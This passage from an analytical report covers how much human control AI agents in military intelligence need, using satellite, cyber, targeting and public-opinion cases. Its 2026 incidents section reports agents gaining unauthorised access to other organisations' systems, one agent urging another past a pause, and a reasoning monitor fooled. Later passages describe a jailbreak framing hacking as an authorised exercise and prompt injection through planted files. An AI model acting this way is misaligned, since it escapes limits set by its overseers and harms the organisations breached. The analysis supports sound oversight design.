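Stronger models are a less complete reply to Davidovic's argument. They would reduce mistaken strikes, so anyone who wants human judgment mainly for safety should find the argument weaker as models improve. But even a model that never confused a lorry with a launcher would leave people with little part in the decision. That matters to those who want a person to answer for each death, or who think killing by machine violates human dignity.

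The argument is therefore strong against a network that searches, combines and ranks information and then shows a commander only the result, but it does not establish that every language-model agent in the kill chain has this effect. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic in any case. The paper recommends no longer treating nominal human approval as the main safeguard, and putting more work into testing people and machines together and into controls that no language model has to interpret.

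### Emergent behaviour as disobedience

Annett and Giordano argue that agents in a military system can exceed the commander's intent by acting in ways that nobody programmed or expected, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They are responding to a commercial writer who welcomed such actions as useful and called them "emergent intelligent behavior". They would keep AI in a supporting role, partly because two opposing systems that react to each other could escalate faster than people can follow.

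The phrase rightly treats an unexpected success as a warning. If a collection agent finds a launcher by angling its camera across the neighbour's border, the staff should be concerned even if the picture is useful. But insubordination is a soldier's refusal to accept authority, and the agent may have followed every word of an order that did not mention cameras. In that case, the fault lies with whoever wrote or approved the order. Permitted steps can also add up to a change of priorities without any agent disobeying. Calling either result insubordination could let the people who fielded the system blame the software.

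### Agents that overstepped their instructions in 2026

Two AI companies have disclosed cases in which their agents took actions they should not have taken on real computer systems. Anthropic reported four, all from security tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because its name matched that of a fictional target. A military intelligence system can make a similar error when it classifies a lorry as a launcher because the two look alike.

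Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no hidden goals and no coordination between agents. The models were trying too hard to do what the exercise asked, so "insubordination" describes these cases poorly. When Anthropic later tested a program that monitors models' reasoning, the program missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, the model from that incident took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time.

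OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in which many agents communicated without authorisation, divided up work and adopted goals from one another while gaining access to another company's systems. One agent recognised that an action was probably unauthorised and paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead. This is strong evidence for the rule that one agent's approval must not count as a human check.

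TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of the new incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research group METR, lists 44 cases, 25 of which combined overreach with some deception.

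None of these figures gives a rate, because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The two companies' main incidents also took place in tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence about attack software such as the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE than about an agent that searches an archive.

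## How much human control each intelligence task needs

Annett and Giordano hold that human approval of the final strike comes too late, but they concede in Breaking Defense that requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Commanders therefore must choose which steps need a person's approval. Officers, scholars and cyber agencies have proposed at least five principles for choosing: lethality, reversibility, distance from the use of force, the time available and legal authority. These principles largely agree on how much human control is needed for translating an intercept and for firing a missile, but they conflict on many of the tasks in between.

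### The five principles

Lethality is the easiest criterion to apply. A person must decide on any action that can itself kill, and most rules on autonomous weapons start from this idea. On its own, this criterion would leave nearly all intelligence work without human control, because reports don't directly kill anyone.

Reversibility is a broader test, which requires people to approve any action that cannot be undone. DefenseScoop reported that Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, would apply it to agents, with a human on the loop for some missions but always in the loop for fires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), recommends human approval "where the cost of error is high". According to Cybersecurity Dive, this includes when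 an agent resets a system, sends data out of a network or deletes critical records.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, proposes basing the level of human control on how reversible an action is and how much is at stake. An agent could gather more sensor data or reposition itself without human approval, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian buildings. Human control would also increase when there was less reason to trust the system's inputs.

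Annett and Giordano (2025) propose giving systems more latitude in combining intelligence than in designating targets, because combining intelligence is further from the use of force. They argue that only people can weigh whether an attack is proportionate or endangers bystanders, so people are most needed where those questions arise. Davidovic is concerned with the distance between a person's judgment and the outcome. By that measure, an agent that merges reports long before a strike may leave human judgment further from the outcome than a missile that steers itself to a vehicle an officer picked.

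For Davidovic, the limit on that distance should depend on why people want human judgment. Someone who mainly wants safety could accept a longer distance than someone who wants a person to answer for each death.

When time is short, Annett and Giordano would allow more autonomy, with safeguards. Oktenli would instead have the system stop a high-stakes action if nobody authorises it in time, because otherwise the machine would be acting without authority. This default suits attacks but not missile defence, where doing nothing lets the missile through.

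Legal authority determines whose approval is needed. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* infers that targeting is not autonomous because an Army manual, FM 3-60, gives commanders the final say on targeting and acceptable risk. But the manual does not establish how much is left for commanders to decide by the time they give their approval.

### Annett and Giordano's five levels

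Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, match people's duties to five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Main danger | What the person or institution owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Combines data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the data | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decides, relying partly on the system | The ranking narrows the choice early | Question the assumptions and logic |
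| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Oversees and can intervene | Passive watching | Fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a set mission | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spreads too thinly | Ethical limits and accountability built into the design |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Sets strategy away from the action | Escalation and unclear command | Institutional control, testing before use and limits in doctrine |

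The table shows that "more latitude" in their 2025 proposal still includes human review. Combining data belongs at level 1, where analysts have to check what the system produces.

The scheme is less help in choosing a level. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short, but a launcher preparing to fire on the port is both dangerous and urgent. The level is also a poor guide to how much a task matters. An agent that ranks suspected launchers for a strike sits at level 2, below an agent that adjusts a drone's route, although its mistakes could be far worse. Annett and Giordano note that reconnaissance software has already narrowed people's options before human review began.

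*Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) separates a person's position in the loop, the tasks that person controls, and when they control them, whereas a single autonomy level combines all three. This approach is closer to an autonomy profile, which has a separate entry for each function, and it suits the four cases below better than a single level does.

### Redirecting a satellite

Suppose cloud covers the forest road and an agent requests a radar satellite image through it. The action is not lethal and is far from any use of force. It could also proceed under Oktenli's examples, because he treats extra sensor collection as reversible.

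A test of reversibility has to include what the enemy learns and does, as well as whether the machine can return to its earlier task. When a radar satellite is switched from watching a harbour to searching a forest, a missile unit with the right receiver may detect its pulses and realise that someone is examining its part of the forest. If the unit then moves its launchers or sets out dummies, pointing the satellite back at the harbour will not undo that. The satellite may also miss a picture of the harbour that it cannot take until its next pass.

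Staff usually know hours ahead when a satellite will pass, so they have time to ask the region's intelligence director, who has the authority to refuse. The director could approve a regular pattern of passes over the whole province and let the agent choose among them. A regular pattern reveals less than a sudden interest in one road, and only a pass outside that pattern would need separate approval.

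### Entering a foreign network only to collect

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of the missile unit's fuel supplier to copy delivery times. Nobody dies, and the agent is not supposed to change anything. The American weapons directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it requires no particular level of human judgment for this task.

Legal authority is the strictest principle in this case. Permission to collect intelligence from a computer does not necessarily include permission to disrupt it. The supplier may also rent servers in the neighbouring state, which the commander wants to keep out of the war. If the supplier discovers the intrusion, its engineers can't easily tell whether the intruder came to read files or to prepare sabotage, and their government may assume sabotage. The commander could not undo that discovery by deleting the copied files.

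Even when an agent breaks into the supplier's computer only to collect intelligence, it may have to change the system by running a program or creating an account to get in. The Five Eyes guidance is meant for organisations running their own agents, not for spies, but its list of high-impact actions includes sending data out of a network, which a collecting agent is designed to do.

Decision-support tools in offensive cyber operations help people plan and carry out an operation but don't execute attacks themselves, according to the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*. Agents can also execute attacks. Oktenli describes an intrusion, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which a model did most of the work against roughly 30 organisations, from reconnaissance to stealing passwords. People took part at only a handful of decision points. The state-linked attackers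 got the model to comply by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise.

An agent sent to spy is vulnerable to the same trick because it reads text that the enemy controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a phishing email can contain instructions that lead an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. The missile unit could hide similar instructions in a file called "fuel deliveries". Oktenli proposes putting the permission check outside the model, where the enemy's text cannot influence it. At the port, an officer would approve entry to each new network and any deliberate change to it, and a separate program would block any entry or deliberate change without that approval. The agent could then search the approved network by itself, though these limits would be harder to enforce on the supplier's computers than on the army's own.

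### Sending a location straight to a firing unit

One of the collection agents that Kinney imagines might send the coordinates of a suspected launcher to a rocket battery. The message itself kills nobody and the staff can withdraw it, so a rule based narrowly on either lethality or reversibility would let the agent send it without human approval. A rule based on how close the task is to the use of force would require a human check, because the next step is an attack.

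The message is reversible only if someone notices the mistake and corrects it before the battery fires. In the port profile, an analyst has up to an hour to review a "launcher" label. If the battery fires six minutes after it receives the coordinates, an analyst who realises after ten minutes that the "launcher" is a timber lorry is too late to prevent the strike.

It also depends on what the people further along do with the message. Suppose an agent sends 100 locations and 10 of them are lorries:

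- If an analyst looks first and catches eight, and the battery's officer stops half of the rest, the battery hits one lorry.
- If the locations go straight to the battery and its officer stops half of the wrong ones, it hits five.
- If the officer assumes that someone has already checked and stops only one in ten, it hits nine.

The figures are invented. The message is equally easy to withdraw in all three cases, but the chance that this reversible step leads to an irreversible one differs, and the amount of control should depend on that chance. Checking each action by itself would miss this. Oktenli makes the same point about sequences of individually harmless steps that can lead to harm.

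Waiting is also risky, because a launcher left alone might hit a port full of troops. The agent could immediately send the crew the location with an order to prepare but not fire. The crew would aim while an analyst looked at the image, and would stand down if no authorised officer approved the attack within a set time. Some launchers would escape. A commander who considers that too dangerous can decide in advance to allow an attack on less evidence when a launcher is raising its missile, but somebody still has to establish that the vehicle is a launcher.

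### Adding a name to a target list

In the last case, an agent adds a man to a target list because his phone keeps appearing near the launchers. An officer will review the list next week. Adding his name isn't lethal, and anyone with access can delete it. Because there is a week to spare, time pressure doesn't justify leaving the step to an agent.

Once the name is on the list, however, somebody has to make a case for removing the man, where before somebody had to make a case for attacking him. A reviewer who spends about 20 seconds on each name, as one Israeli officer said he did, is unlikely to do that.

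The entry can have effects before the review. Other agents may read the list, watch the man's house and flag the people he meets. By the following week his file has grown, partly because his name was on the list. Deleting his name would not delete the file or clear the people he met of suspicion.

Human Rights Watch warns that statistical inference may replace the qualitative judgment the laws of war demand. A phone near launchers is a statistical pattern, but its owner might be a forester. The law requires a judgment about whether he belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking a direct part in the fighting.

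Forbidding AI agents to add names to the target list could achieve little if analysts simply copy in the names the agents suggest. A better arrangement would keep suggestions in a separate research file that strike planners cannot use, and delete each one after a week unless a person renews it. Anyone who nominated a person for the target list would have to write down the reasons and cite the underlying evidence. This would limit the list to the number of cases analysts can examine, and some commanders would see that limit as the arrangement's main drawback.

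### The military case for less control

In the AI strategy that the Department of War issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also called obstacles in testing and data sharing "operational risks" and ordered monthly reports on how fast AI was being deployed.

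Much of this concerns how quickly the Pentagon adopts software, not how quickly a commander acts in battle. Skipping a test before a war might save months, but it doesn't help the commander act faster once the launcher is on the road. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability.

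The case for autonomy is stronger in battle. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that machines can keep up pressure when tired operators must pause, keep people out of danger, and be run in large numbers by one person. Oktenli, who wants firm limits, agrees that slowing machines to human speed would give the advantage to an enemy who did not slow theirs.

Annett and Giordano accept some delay because it allows a more accurate judgment. In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, they add that a fast system can come to rely on its own output. If software infers from its own data that a strike destroyed a launcher, and the next plan assumes that it did, the staff may be working quickly from a false picture. That risk is a good reason to have someone check results on the ground, but not to require approval for every search of an archive.

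Losing communications is a serious problem for a drone that has to finish its mission alone. AI already helps drones in Ukraine survive electronic warfare, according to Nous Group's *The human firewall*, a consultancy paper. Lost communications are a weaker argument for autonomy in an intelligence network, which needs links for most of its work. An agent that cannot reach the duty officer may also be unable to reach the rocket battery. It can keep taking photographs within its limits and store them until the link returns. Only tasks that cannot wait that long need wider permission in advance.

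Supporters of delegation also point to enemies who may delegate more. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* states that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing people. Both governments have accepted human control in principle, though in loose terms, and there is little public evidence of what their forces do in practice.

Even if the claim is right, the enemy would not gain equally from every task it delegated. Faster missile defence would be a real advantage, while a longer list of unchecked names might mostly produce wasted attacks and dead civilians. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that opponents can exploit reliance on autonomy by planting false data or jamming signals. It also argues that supervision by a human on the loop "collapses" under realistic conditions. If so, one operator watching twenty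 drones is a poor compromise, and the commander should use either tight limits set beforehand or real approval of fewer actions.

### What the public accepts

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The averages below give each country equal weight:

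| Use of AI | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find supply routes | 5.27 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | Britain, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | Britain, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | Britain, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
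| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.92 | Britain, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | Britain, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

Respondents objected most to killing without human intervention. Their ratings for analysing satellite images and identifying targets for air strikes differed by only about 0.2 points. Public opinion therefore gives little support to the idea that human control should increase steadily as a task gets closer to the use of force. But respondents were not told who would check the air strike targets, and many may have assumed that somebody would.

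Americans agreed strongly, at 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, yet they rated the fully autonomous system 4.31, slightly above the midpoint. That rating may be partly due to the question describing the system as a defence system.

Support was associated mainly with believing that AI benefits society, and less strongly with readiness to use military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, possibly because they expected rivals to use it. Jungherr and colleagues can't establish causes from a single survey.

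The averages may also be somewhat high because about one person in eight rated none of the six uses, and those people tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy. In the French sample, more than a quarter rated none. Interviews ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so nearly all took place before the Iran war and the strike on the school in Minab could affect the answers.

### Control task by task

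The hard cases suggest using each principle for a different purpose. The chance that a step leads to irreversible harm should determine how much control it needs, and legal authority should determine who exercises that control. The time available should affect whether that person decides beforehand or as events unfold, but a person should decide in either case. Lethality and distance from force are useful warning signs, but neither would have revealed the problem with the satellite.

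In the table, "free" means the agent acts within set limits and people check samples of its work later. "Supervise" means it acts unless a person stops it, and "approve" means it waits for a person's approval. The time column shows the level of control that the task's usual pace allows.

| Task | Lethality | Reversibility | Distance from force | Time available | Legal authority | Remaining disagreement |
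|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an intercept | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free, if the collection was lawful | How many translations people should check |
| Label vehicles in images | Free | Supervise | Free, unless a strike may follow | Supervise | Free | Whether "launcher" already amounts to a nomination |
| Draft an assessment | Free | Approve before release | Free | Approve | Approve | How much of the evidence the analyst must open |
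| Move a drone | Free | Supervise | Free | Supervise | Free inside the approved area | Who notices when small moves add up to a new priority |
| Redirect a satellite | Free | Approve | Free | Approve | Approve | Whether approval of a regular pattern is enough |
| Collect inside a foreign network | Free | Approve | Free | Approve | Approve | Whether one approval can cover several networks |
| Warn ships of a possible launcher | Free | Supervise | Free | Free | Free, under standing orders | How many false alarms captains will tolerate |
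| Send a location to a firing unit | Free | Approve | Approve | Supervise | Approve | Whether a commander may approve a type of target in advance |
| Add a name to a target list | Free | Free on paper, approve in practice | Approve | Approve | Approve | Whether agents should suggest names at all |
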